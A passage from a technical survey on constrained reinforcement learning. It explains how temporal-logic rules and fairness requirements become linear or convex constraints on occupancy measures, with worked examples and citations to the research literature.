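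*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses three classic control problems in linear temporal logic (LTL). A pole balanced on a cart must always stay up, a car must eventually reach its goal, and a pendulum must eventually always stay up. The pendulum can take any finite time to swing up, but after some point it must never fall. Reversing the operators to "always eventually up" gives a weaker rule, which only requires the pendulum to be up infinitely often.

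The alarm rule reads "always: if an alarm sounds, the agent answers at the next step or the one after".

LTL cannot express some simple patterns, such as "the light is on at every second step, whatever it does in between", but the wider class of omega-regular rules includes them. These are exactly the rules that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads the trajectory one step at a time and updates its state by fixed instructions. Rules that require unlimited counting, such as "the agent never answers more times than alarms have sounded", are outside the class, although a finite counter is enough if the task has a fixed length.

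### Answering every alarm within two steps

If one answer deals with every alarm that has sounded so far, the automaton has to track only the alarm that has gone unanswered longest, so four states are enough. The table shows how the agent's action changes each state.

| Automaton state | If the agent answers | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing waiting | Nothing waiting | Nothing waiting |
| Two steps left | Nothing waiting | One step left |
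| One step left | Nothing waiting | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed |

If a new alarm sounds during the step, "nothing waiting" becomes "two steps left" and the other states stay the same.

The product MDP pairs every state of the MDP with every state of the automaton. The MDP half of each pair still changes at random, and the automaton half follows the table. A trajectory breaks the rule exactly when it enters "failed", which can happen only once. The probability of breaking the rule is therefore linear in the product MDP's occupancy measure, for the same reason as the probability of first entering a danger zone.

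The rule that an alarm must be answered is not linear in the original model's occupancy measure. For example, in a three-step shift, an alarm flashes at step 1 with probability 0.2. At steps 2 and 3, the agent either works, which earns 1, or answers, which earns nothing. The original state includes only the step number and whether an alarm is flashing now. One policy answers at step 2 with probability 0.75 if the alarm flashed, and otherwise always works. Another ignores the alarm and answers at step 2 with probability 0.15. Both answer at step 2 in 15% of runs and never at step 3, so they have the same occupancy measure. But the policy that responds to the alarm keeps the rule in 95% of runs, while the one that ignores it does so in only 83%.

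In the product, let u₂ be the probability that an alarm is waiting at step 2 and the agent answers it, and let u₃ be the same for step 3. Then

chance of keeping the rule = 0.8 + u₂ + u₃.

If this must be at least 0.95, the agent needs u₂ + u₃ ≥ 0.15 and can earn at most 2 − 0.15 = 1.85. An agent without memory would have to answer with probability 0.75 whether or not an alarm had flashed, and would earn 1.25.

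*Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Low and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result for tasks of fixed length. Its product model has a second reward, which is 1 if the run ends with the automaton in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. For every policy, the expected value of this reward is the probability of keeping the rule, and the ordinary reward is the same as in the original model. Requiring a minimum probability of keeping the rule therefore adds one inequality to the linear program of a constrained MDP.

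### How large the automaton becomes

Small changes to a rule can greatly change the memory it needs. If one answer clears all alarms, a deadline of k steps requires k + 2 automaton states. If every alarm needs its own answer, the automaton must record which of the last k steps had alarms still unanswered, which takes 2ᵏ + 1 states. For a deadline of ten steps, the two rules require 12 and 1,025 states. Visiting n places in a fixed order requires n + 1 states, but visiting them in any order requires 2ⁿ, one for each set of places already visited.

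Rules with nested time limits need several counters. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2021) considers rules such as "reach a location within t₁ minutes and remain there for t₂ minutes". One type of counter tracks whether a condition has held throughout the last T + 1 steps. It rises by one while the condition holds and returns to 0 when it fails. Another type tracks whether the condition has held at least once in that period. It is set to T + 1 whenever the condition holds and otherwise falls by one. Each counter has T + 2 possible values, and a final three-valued flag records the status of the whole rule. With two counters and T = 10, the model has 12 × 12 × 3 = 432 times as many states.

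In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length n of the LTL formula, growing roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. This is 65,536 at n = 4 and over four billion at n = 5. The running time is still polynomial in the size of the MDP, which Etessami and colleagues note is typically far larger than the formula. They also note that the worst case is already doubly exponential for a single LTL rule, so having several rules doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class.

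A rule can also look harder than it is because its formula is long. Yang and colleagues observe that "a holds for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 terms in plain LTL, but a simple counter can check it.

Adding agents multiplies the size of the model again, because a joint plan must cover every combination of their states and actions. Kalagarla and colleagues (2024) avoid this for two agents by planning for each separately, assuming the other follows its own rule with high probability. In their tests, this made the problem about ten times smaller and faster to solve, with rewards close to the best possible.

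In continuous spaces, the automaton is still finite but the occupancy measure is infinite-dimensional. *Optimal Control of Hybrid Systems via Measure Relaxations* (Buehrle, Taş and Stiller, 2025) combines an automaton with continuous motion and solves a convex approximation that gives a lower bound on the cost. In a puzzle where a robot must collect a key before passing each door, the bound was 3.82 and the best trajectory found cost 4.70. For two rovers that had to collect and transmit data, the bound was 0.16 and the cost was 2.26, a gap too large to show whether the plan was close to optimal.

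### Rules about runs that never end

Suppose a patrol robot must visit its charger infinitely often. Whether it follows this rule can't be determined from any finite part of its trajectory, so the automaton can't accept a trajectory based on the state it ends in. One common type, the deterministic Rabin automaton, instead has one or more pairs of sets of states, each with a good set and a bad set. It accepts a trajectory if, for at least one pair, the trajectory visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often.

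Even in the product MDP, the long-run average occupancy measure does not determine whether a robot follows a rule to visit its charger infinitely often. A robot that visits at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on follows the rule, but the fraction of time it spends at the charger shrinks to zero, which is also the fraction for a robot that never visits.

The solution is to look at which states a trajectory visits infinitely often. In a finite MDP, under any policy, these states form an end component with probability 1. An end component is a set of states, with some allowed actions in each, where the allowed actions never lead out of the set and let the agent get from any state in it to any other. An end component of the product is accepting if it contains a good state and no bad state from the same pair. The probability of keeping the rule is therefore the probability that the trajectory eventually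 settles in an accepting end component.

Once the agent is inside such a component, it can keep the rule by choosing at random among the allowed actions forever, because it will then visit every state in the component infinitely often with probability 1. The rule about infinite behaviour therefore reduces to a requirement to reach one of these components.

Etessami and colleagues turn this into a linear program for several rules at once. For each set of rules, they find the states from which the agent can keep all of them with probability 1. In each of these states, they add an action that commits the agent to keeping those rules from then on and leads to a new absorbing state for that set. The probability of keeping a given rule is the sum of the probabilities of entering the absorbing states whose sets include it. This sum is linear, so the reachability program described earlier can limit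 or maximise it.

### Why several rules may need both randomness and memory

An agent never needs to randomise to meet a single omega-regular objective, but it may need to when there are two. In an example from Etessami and colleagues, the agent starts in a state where it can stay or leave for a second state, from which it can never return. One objective is to visit the first state infinitely often, and the other is to visit the second state infinitely often. The agent must meet each objective with positive probability, which it can do only by randomising.

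A deterministic policy either stays forever or leaves at some point, so it always breaks one of the rules. A stationary policy does too, for the same reason as in the wait-or-go example. The agent needs to toss a coin once and remember the result, and it then keeps each rule with probability 1/2.

The linear program can find this policy because the added actions work like the earlier "remain here for ever" action. The absorbing state that the agent enters stores the result of the coin toss.

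### One objective and one constraint

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, study an agent that maximises the probability of keeping one omega-regular rule while keeping another with probability at least p. Their linear program uses maximal end components, which are end components that are not part of a larger one. These don't overlap, and an agent that moves from one to another can never return, so the program can treat each component as a single point, with only one-way moves between points. Its variables are the probabilities of settling in each component to keep one of the rules, and of leaving it by each available exit. For each component, these probabilities add up to the probability of arriving there.

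In their worked example, action a leads with probability 0.75 to a component where the agent can keep both rules, and otherwise to a dead end where it can keep neither. Action b leads to a component where it can keep only the constraint. From there it may move on to one where it can keep only the objective. Let α be the probability of choosing a and y the probability of choosing b and then moving on. With p = 0.9, the problem reduces to

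maximise 0.75α + y

subject to 0.75α + (1 − α − y) ≥ 0.9, which simplifies to 0.25α + y ≤ 0.1.

For each point of constraint violation, action a adds 3 points to the objective and moving on adds 1. The best solution is α = 0.4 and y = 0, so the agent satisfies the objective with probability 0.3 and the constraint with probability exactly 0.9.

Wagner and colleagues prove that some mix of two stationary policies is always optimal for this kind of problem if at least one policy satisfies the constraint. Without the constraint, every corner of the feasible set has at most one positive variable per component, so the agent either settles in that component or leaves it by one particular exit. As in the working/hazard example, adding a single constraint can create new corners, each on an edge between two old ones. To implement a new corner, the agent tosses a biased coin at the start to choose between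 the policies at the ends of that edge, then follows the chosen policy forever. These policies are stationary in the product MDP, so in the original environment the agent must still track the status of both rules. If the constraint must hold with probability 1, one stationary policy is enough.

Another of their examples shows why the mix is necessary. The agent can stay at a starred state or leave it for ever. The objective is to maximise the probability of visiting the star infinitely often, and the constraint is to visit it only finitely often with probability at least 0.9. Every stationary policy that satisfies the constraint eventually leaves with probability 1, so it scores 0. An agent that decides at the start to stay for ever with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves, scores 0.1. No policy that satisfies the constraint can do better, because the probabilities of visiting the star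 infinitely often and finitely often sum to 1.

### Why discounted rewards cannot stand in for these rules

Discounting rewards with a γ close to 1 does not solve the last example. Suppose that the agent must spend 90% of its discounted time away from the star and maximises its discounted time at the star. The optimal stationary policy leaves the star with probability 0.091 at every step when γ = 0.99, and with probability 0.009 when γ = 0.999. In both cases, the discounted share of time at the star is 10%, but the agent is certain to leave eventually. Its probability of visiting the star infinitely often is therefore 0 for every γ, and does not approach 0.1 as γ approaches 1.

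Discounting can fail even without a constraint if the transition probabilities are unknown. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves this for the simple rule "eventually reach the goal". It constructs an environment where, for any rewards and discount factor the designer chooses, some transition probabilities make a policy optimal for the rewards but not for the rule. This holds even if the rewards depend on the entire past.

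Their proof compares a fast, risky route with a slow, certain one. Suppose the fast route reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.99 and otherwise never does, while the slow route has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it at each step. The slow route is more likely to satisfy the rule because it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. But if reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the fast route has a discounted value of about 0.98 and the slow one about 0.09. The slow route has the higher value only when γ exceeds about 0.99999, and if it were ten times slower, γ would have to be even closer to 1.

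For a single omega-regular objective in a known environment, some γ is high enough. Alur and colleagues describe several methods that rely on this and note that the required value depends on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that setting γ very close to 1 as a precaution makes learning slow and often unstable.

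### Average rewards with memory

Long-run average rewards give late events as much weight as early ones, but they also need memory to express some rules. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, where a car must "visit the petrol station exactly once" and can either stay where it is or drive to the station and back. A car that makes one trip and then stays put keeps the rule, and a car that never moves breaks it. If rewards depend only on the current transition, both cars have the same long-run average reward, because one trip has no effect on an infinite average. So no such reward can make only the rule-keeping policies optimal, even if the designer knows every transition probability.

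A reward machine solves the problem because it has some memory. Here it records whether the car has visited the station never, once or more than once, and gives a reward of 1 per step only while the car has visited exactly once.

For rules such as "infinitely often", Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine that reads only the labels of states, such as "at the charger", works in every environment. In the long run, a machine with finite memory gives less reward per step when visits to the required states are very rare. A policy that visits often but may fail altogether can therefore receive more reward than one that visits rarely but is certain to continue. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could do better.

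Le and colleagues proved that a machine can assign rewards so that any policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of keeping the rule, whatever the transition probabilities are. Their machine tracks the automaton's state and the transitions the agent has seen so far, and uses these to work out the accepting end components. It gives the full reward only if the agent settles into a simple accepting component, which has one allowed action in each state. If it gave a reward of 1 for every step in any accepting component, the agent could get the full reward while circling in a part that has no good state.

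With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 200 possible transitions, so a memory of the transitions seen so far has 2²⁰⁰ possible values. A single run passes through at most 201 of these values, since the set of seen transitions only grows, but a planner could not list all 2²⁰⁰ in a linear program.

Wagner and colleagues show that this translation can fail when it is applied separately to an objective and a constraint, with the constraint written as a limit on the second average reward. Their example has two states, and at each step the agent can stay or switch. The objective is to visit the first state infinitely often, and the constraint is to visit the second infinitely often with probability 1. Switching back and forth forever satisfies both. But the constraint's reward machine gives full reward only if the agent eventually stays in the second state forever, which violates the objective.

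They use one memory for both rules. The agent has extra actions with which it announces the end component where it intends to stay. If that component is accepting for both rules, the agent earns both rewards as long as it stays there. An optimal policy for the resulting average-reward problem gives an optimal policy for the original problem. Since average rewards are linear in the long-run average occupancy measure, the constraint is linear in this extended model.

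Algorithms that learn from average rewards in a single run without resets typically need a communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Adding an automaton can destroy this property by introducing a "failed" state that the agent can never leave. Kazemi and colleagues therefore consider only rules that no finite stretch of behaviour can break, such as "visit the charger infinitely often". They construct a reward machine for these rules that keeps the product communicating, and prove that learning converges. The petrol station rule does not qualify, because a second visit breaks it permanently.

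### Learning a rule from a finite sample

The linear programs above are exact if the transition probabilities are known. When an agent has to learn them, the usual standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which requires the algorithm to return a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of samples that depends on the size of the environment and the desired accuracy but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL rule is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a trajectory satisfies it.

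To see why, imagine two environments that look the same at first. In one, action a₁ leads to the goal with probability p at each step and a₂ leads to a trap with probability p. In the other, the actions are reversed. Nothing else ever happens, so until the agent has seen one of these transitions it can only guess which action is right. The right action reaches the goal with probability 1 and the wrong one never does. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ in both environments, the agent needs at least

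N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 if p is 1 in 1,000 and 1.6 million if p is 1 in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough. Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that rules of the form "always stay safe" are not PAC-learnable. They attribute this to a lack of robustness, because a tiny error in an estimated probability can change the value of a policy from 1 to 0. For example, an action that never fails keeps the agent safe forever, but one that fails once in a million steps is certain to fail eventually.

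A finite horizon removes this sensitivity. If a failure has probability p at each step, it happens within H steps with probability at most Hp, so transitions too rare to appear in a large sample have little effect. The rule "answer every alarm within two steps" is therefore PAC-learnable when the agent runs for 1,000 steps, but not when it runs forever.

Without a deadline, an agent can still learn in the limit. Wagner and colleagues re-estimate the transition probabilities as data arrives and re-solve their linear program each time. With probability 1, both the constraint violation and the shortfall in the objective shrink to zero, but the agent can't know how close they are to zero at any particular time. Le and colleagues prove a similar result for a single rule by solving a sequence of discounted problems.

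To get a guarantee after finitely many samples, the designer has to know more about the environment or require less of the agent. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm that works if the designer supplies a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability, which rules out the very small values of p. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) instead changes what the rule means, using a version of the logic in which later events count for less. Small errors in the transition probabilities then have only small effects, so PAC learning is possible. But a violation far in the future also has almost no effect, as with a discounted limit on the chance of danger.

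## Which fairness requirements are linear?

Fairness requirements limit how differently an agent may treat the people its decisions affect. They can be written on an occupancy measure only if the state records whom each decision concerns. A lender's state, for example, might hold the applicant's credit score and group, A or B. Many fairness requirements are then limits on weighted sums of visits, which are linear. Requirements that compare one group's rate with another's may not be linear, and those that depend on who received what in a particular run need memory of that run.

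### Shares, minimums and gaps

"At least 30% of inspections must be in the northern district" compares two expected counts, so it is linear for the same reason as a limit on energy per delivery. A minimum expected return (expected total reward) for each group is linear too. A limit on the gap between the expected returns V_A and V_B is a pair of linear constraints, one for each direction:

V_A − V_B ≤ ε and V_B − V_A ≤ ε.

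A rate is also linear if the requirement compares it with a fixed number. "The lender may deny at most 5% of visits by group B" means

expected denials of B − 0.05 × expected visits by B ≤ 0.

The cost function for this constraint assigns 0.95 to each denial of a B applicant and −0.05 to each approval, so 19 approvals offset one denial. The lender can also satisfy the constraint by ensuring that nobody from group B applies, because the numbers of denials and approvals are then both zero. Requiring a minimum share of visits by group B, which is also a linear constraint, prevents this.

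### Comparing two rates

Demographic parity requires the same rate of good outcomes in every group. If u_A and u_B are the expected numbers of approvals and n_A and n_B the expected numbers of visits, it requires

u_A/n_A = u_B/n_B, which is the same as u_A n_B = u_B n_A.

If the lender's actions don't affect how often each group applies, n_A and n_B are known numbers and the equation is linear. Otherwise, each side is a product of two unknowns.

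The mixing test shows what goes wrong in that case. Suppose the lender can advertise in two places, one attracting mostly group A and the other mostly group B. Policy 1 advertises in the first place and approves 90% of each group. Policy 2 advertises in the second and approves 10% of each group.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by A, as a share of all visits | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
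| Visits by B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Approvals of A | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Approvals of B | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Approval rate for A | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Approval rate for B | 90% | 10% | 26% |

The shares in the mix are averages of the two policies' shares, but the rates are not averages of the two policies' rates. Most A applicants arrive when the lender is generous and most B applicants arrive when it is strict, so two policies with perfect parity combine into one with a 48-point gap.

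An operator might still accept the coin toss, since the lender treats both groups alike in every run. But if the state at each decision is just the applicant's group, a planner that picks this occupancy measure and divides each state-action occupancy by the state's total occupancy will get a policy that approves A with probability 0.74 and B with probability 0.26 in every run.

We can recover linear constraints by fixing a target rate r and requiring both groups' rates to lie between r and r + ε. The planner solves one linear program for each r and keeps the best solution, as with the cut-offs for CVaR. With a small ε, policy 1 satisfies the constraints at r = 0.9 and policy 2 satisfies them at r = 0.1, but the mix doesn't satisfy them for any r.

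### Groups that the agent cannot change

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, give a linear program for the case where each trajectory follows one person whose group never changes. If a fraction p_A of people start in group A, then A also accounts for a fraction p_A of visits at every step. With b_A and b_B as the expected benefit that the policy gives to people in each group, weighted by how common the group is, parity becomes

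|b_A/p_A − b_B/p_B| ≤ ε.

The benefit need not match the lender's reward, since an applicant may care about getting a loan while the lender cares about profit. The same program handles equal opportunity, which compares only the people in each group who are qualified at the start.

In some MDPs, no policy satisfies the constraint. A policy that satisfies it always exists if the benefit depends only on the action, such as 1 for a loan and 0 for a denial, because the lender can approve everyone with the same probability. The best fair policy may have to randomise, as in any constrained MDP.

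If people can move between groups, Wen and colleagues replace the linear program with a search that samples many policies, keeps the most promising and samples again near them. The search may stop at a policy that is only locally best. Alternatively, the state can record the group in which each person starts, which makes the constraint linear again because it concerns that starting group. However, the agent may then treat two people in identical circumstances differently because they started in different groups.

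Simulations by Wen and colleagues show why the constraint has to cover the whole process. In them, a bank uses past loans to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, and a denial makes the applicant less able to repay in future. The researchers compared their method with two that do not model this effect. One assumed that decisions would not change the applicants, and it learned unfair policies. The other guarded against the worst possible change at each step, and it learned fair policies that performed poorly.

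For a bank that does not know the transition probabilities, they suggest starting with random decisions, which satisfy parity when the benefit depends only on the action. The bank then estimates these probabilities and solves the program with half the permitted gap. With high probability, every policy it uses during this process stays within the full permitted gap.

### Parity on average and parity at every step

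A constraint on discounted totals allows unfairness at one time to offset unfairness at another. Suppose a lender approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B for seven steps, then does the reverse forever. With γ = 0.9, the discounted approval rates are 52% and 48%, so the lender satisfies a 5-point limit on the difference between them, even though the gap at every step is 100 points.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) instead requires group fairness at each time step, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also imposes its constraints step by step. If the groups are fixed, this takes two linear inequalities per step in the per-time-step occupancy measure. Parity among qualified people is harder because earlier loans may affect who is qualified at step 10, so the number of qualified people in each group is again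 an unknown that the agent influences.

*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) requires the average expected gain in qualification to be the same in every group. Gains add up over time, so if the groups are fixed, a limit on the difference in average gain between groups is linear in the occupancy measure.

### Welfare functions

Another approach is to combine everyone's expected returns into a single welfare score. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) considers scores that never fall when someone's return rises, don't depend on who receives which return, are concave, and equal c when everyone receives c. Three common examples are the return of the worst-off person, Nash welfare (the geometric mean of the returns) and the generalised Gini function, which sorts the returns from lowest to highest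 and gives the lower ones more weight.

Suppose an agent divides its time between two groups. Its time is worth 10 per hour to A and 4 per hour to B.

| What the agent maximises | Share of time for A | A's return | B's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Worst-off group | 0.286 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Nash welfare | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Gini, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.286 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Gini, weights 0.67 and 0.33 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

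The Gini function is piecewise linear, so its maximum is at a corner. The maximum jumps from one extreme to the other when the weight on the lower return is 10/14, or about 0.71.

Expected returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so each of these scores is a concave function of it. If two policies each achieve a welfare of at least m, so does any mix of them, which makes a minimum level of welfare a convex constraint. In two of the three cases it is also linear. The worst-off group has at least m exactly when every group does, which takes one inequality per group. A Gini score of at least m with weights 0.8 and 0.2 means

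0.8V_A + 0.2V_B ≥ m and 0.2V_A + 0.8V_B ≥ m,

since the lower of the two sums is the score. With n groups there is one inequality per ordering, or 3,628,800 for ten groups, but a standard reformulation needs only about n² extra unknowns. It uses cut-offs, much like CVaR. Here the program can choose the cut-offs itself, because it compares them with expected returns, which are linear in x, and not with the costs of individual runs.

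A limit on the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, is linear for positive returns. The index is at most g when

Σᵢ,ⱼ |Vᵢ − Vⱼ| ≤ 2ng Σᵢ Vᵢ,

and a pair of inequalities can replace each absolute value. A minimum for Nash welfare, such as V_A · V_B ≥ 9, has a curved boundary in general and needs the convex methods that Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and others have developed.

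### Fair expectations and fair outcomes

When participants are interchangeable, making their expected returns fair doesn't lower the total return. Tu and colleagues prove this for a platform that coordinates many identical participants, such as taxis. Averaging any policy's occupancy measure over every way of swapping the participants' names leaves the platform's reward and the participants' average return unchanged, and every participant now expects that average. The welfare score is concave and doesn't depend on names, so this averaging cannot lower it. The planner can therefore maximise the total return, provided that the policy doesn't depend on names either, and only has to track how many participants are in each state. For ten machines with three possible conditions, this reduces the number of states from 59,049 to 66.

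Outcomes can still be unequal when their expectations are equal. Suppose two drivers compete for two trips, each worth 1, and the state records only the step number.

| How the dispatcher assigns the trips | Each driver's expected trips | Expected trips of whoever gets fewer |
|---|---|---|
| One coin toss, and the winner gets both | 1 | 0 |
| A separate coin toss for each trip | 1 | 0.5 |
| A coin toss for the first trip, and the other driver gets the second | 1 | 1 |

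As in the earlier example with safe and risky actions, all three policies have the same occupancy measure, so a constraint on expected returns treats them as equally fair.

If u is the list of what each person receives in a run and W is the welfare score, the operator has to choose between constraining the welfare of the expected amounts, W(E[u]), and the expected welfare of the actual outcomes, E[W(u)]. Because W is concave, E[W(u)] is never higher than W(E[u]). Once the state records what each person has received, every possible final record has a fixed score, so E[W(u)] is linear in the extended model's occupancy measure. This linearity holds for any W, including Nash welfare.

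Requiring actual outcomes to be exactly equal is often unreasonable in short runs. In an example from *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a company sees three candidates from each of two groups, A and B, and hires one from A and two from B. It is too early to infer bias from this gap of 1/3 in hiring rates, but the same gap after 1,000 candidates would suggest it. If the company decided on each candidate by tossing a fair coin, the gap would be at least 1/3 in about 69% of runs. A limit on the probability of a large gap allows for such chance variation and is also linear in the extended model.

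### Remembering whose turn it is

A dispatcher with no memory, not even of the step number, cannot alternate between two drivers. If it tosses a fair coin for every trip, the gap between the drivers' trip totals is typically about 10 after 100 trips and 100 after 10,000. To keep the gap small, it has to remember which driver has had fewer trips.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) also considers when fairness should be assessed. In its example, two countries each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to the first country for two months and then to the second, and the other splits each shipment equally. Both plans are fair at the end, but under the first plan the gap between the countries' running totals is 20,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 0 after each successive month. The paper distinguishes checks at the end, at regular intervals,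 at every step and after chosen events, such as each million doses. If the overall score is the sum of the scores at each check, it is an ordinary reward in a model whose state holds the running totals and the timing of the checks. If the overall score is instead the worst score at any check, the state must also record the worst score so far.

They prove that a finite memory is enough to track how well each person has done exactly when there are finitely many possible values and a finite automaton can compute the current value from the history. Unbounded running totals do not qualify, just as they do not for temporal rules.

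A fixed order takes much less memory than a flexible one, as with visiting several places. Serving five customers in a fixed rotation takes five memory values, while serving them in any order, with no second turns until everyone has had one, takes 31. Tracking exactly how many doughnuts each of the five has received, up to 100 in total, takes about 97 million memory values.

Large memories also slow learning, because the agent has to learn what to do for each record of the past. FairQCM, an algorithm by Alamdari and colleagues, reuses each experience by calculating what would have happened if the memory had held other values. They tested it on sharing 100 doughnuts among five customers who were not always at the counter, and on lending to two groups while maintaining a 10% profit margin. In both tests it scored higher on fairness than agents that learned only from actual experiences.

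Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, reduce the memory by letting old benefits fade. Each person's record changes by

Z ← γₚZ + u,

where u is the latest benefit. If u is at most 1 and γₚ = 0.99, Z never exceeds 100, and a benefit loses half its weight after 69 steps. In their tests, an agent repeatedly gave two items to ten people, two of whom consistently valued them highly. With undiscounted totals, the agent learned to share fairly over episodes of up to about 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than an agent without memory. With fading records, it learned fair policies at every length.

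Fading makes learning easier, but it doesn't make the linear program practical at this size. Even with each record rounded to the nearest 0.1, there are about 1,000 possible values per person, or 10³⁰ combinations for ten people. Fading also changes the requirement, since the agent eventually stops compensating for an old imbalance. Kumar and Yeoh argue that this can be desirable. If Alice is the only participant for ten steps and then Bob joins, an agent with perfect recall gives everything to Bob until he has caught up, although Alice took nothing from him.

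### Choosing one policy for people who disagree

Welfare scores that compare people's returns assume a common scale. In the time-sharing example, suppose group B reports its rewards in a smaller unit, so that an hour is worth 40 instead of 4. Maximising the total then gives all the time to B instead of A, and maximising the worst-off group's return raises A's share from 0.286 to 0.8. The Nash solution does not depend on the unit, but it depends on the zero point. If we added 6 to B's original return regardless of what the agent did, the Nash solution would give all the time to A.

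*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids the problem by using only each person's ranking of policies. A policy's rank for a person is the share of the occupancy polytope's volume that is no better for that person than the policy itself. A policy is q-quantile fair if its rank is at least q for everyone. In the time-sharing example, giving A a share p of the time has rank p for A and 1 − p for B, so an equal split has rank 0.5 for both, whatever units they use.

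For a given q, this requirement is linear. The planner finds the return that each person gets at rank q and makes it that person's minimum. It then raises q until the linear program has no solution. Measuring volumes is difficult and requires approximation. In their experiments, Alamdari and colleagues sampled 500,000 random policies and fitted a curve to each person's returns.

They prove that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for everyone, however many people there are. The centre of mass of the polytope is such a policy, because any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. No higher guarantee is possible in general. If there are three actions and each of three people dislikes a different one, every policy gives someone their disliked action with probability at least 1/3, so at most 4/9 of policies are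 as bad or worse for that person. With more people and actions, this fraction falls towards 1/e.

Ranking by volume makes the result depend on how the designer describes the actions. If we list "serve A" twice under different names, policies that favour A fill more of the polytope's volume. The policy that equalises the ranks then serves A 71% of the time instead of 50%, although nothing has changed for either group.

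Alamdari and colleagues also adapt voting rules, and some of these are not linear. Plurality selects the policy that is optimal for the largest number of people. If one policy is optimal only for Alice and another only for Bob, a coin toss between them is optimal for neither, so the requirement that a policy be optimal for at least one person fails the mixing test. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/√n of the highest possible count for n people. Alamdari and colleagues solve a mixed-integer program with one yes-or-no variable per person, which can be slow but worked in their experiments.

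In the experiments, an agent monitored five warehouses one at a time, and ten people cared about different warehouses. With each person's returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the Gini index was 0.06 for the policy with the highest quantile fairness, 0.20 for the one with the highest total and 0.21 for the one that put the worst-off person first. Much of this difference probably comes from scaling, because the total and worst-off rules used the original rewards, whose sizes varied widely between people.

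## Which requirements are convex but not linear, and what does that cost?

Several common safety requirements, such as staying close to a trusted policy or keeping behaviour varied, are convex but have curved boundaries, as does a minimum level of Nash welfare. A planner can still find the best policy under such a requirement, because every local optimum of a convex problem is also a global one. But doing so takes slower methods than solving a single linear program, and the limits are harder to interpret.

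### Staying close to a trusted policy

Suppose an operator trusts a policy π₀, perhaps one that imitates careful human drivers, and wants a better policy that behaves similarly. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, we divide the probability of each trajectory under the new policy π by its probability under π₀, then average the logarithm of this ratio over the trajectories that π produces. The result is 0 if both policies give every trajectory the same probability, and positive otherwise.

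If π is stationary, the probability of a trajectory is a product of the starting probability, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities. The starting and transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. The logarithm turns the rest into a sum with one term, log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)), for each step. The expectation of this sum weights each term by its occupancy:

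D = Σₛ,ₐ x(s,a) · log( π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ).

With discounting, this is the divergence between trajectories of random length, with γ as the chance of continuing.

The formula looks like an expected cost, but here the cost of a state-action pair depends on π, and therefore on x. Substituting π(a|s) = x(s,a)/Σ_b x(s,b) gives

D(x) = Σₛ,ₐ x(s,a) · log( x(s,a) / [π₀(a|s) · Σ_b x(s,b)] ).

Each term has the form u log(u/v), where u and v are both linear in x. The log-sum inequality says that

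(u₁ + u₂) log((u₁ + u₂)/(v₁ + v₂)) ≤ u₁ log(u₁/v₁) + u₂ log(u₂/v₂).

Doubling u and v doubles u log(u/v), so this inequality makes the function convex. D is therefore convex in x, and "D is at most d" is a convex constraint. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) writes the penalty that developers apply when they train chatbots from human feedback as the same quantity multiplied by 1 − γ.

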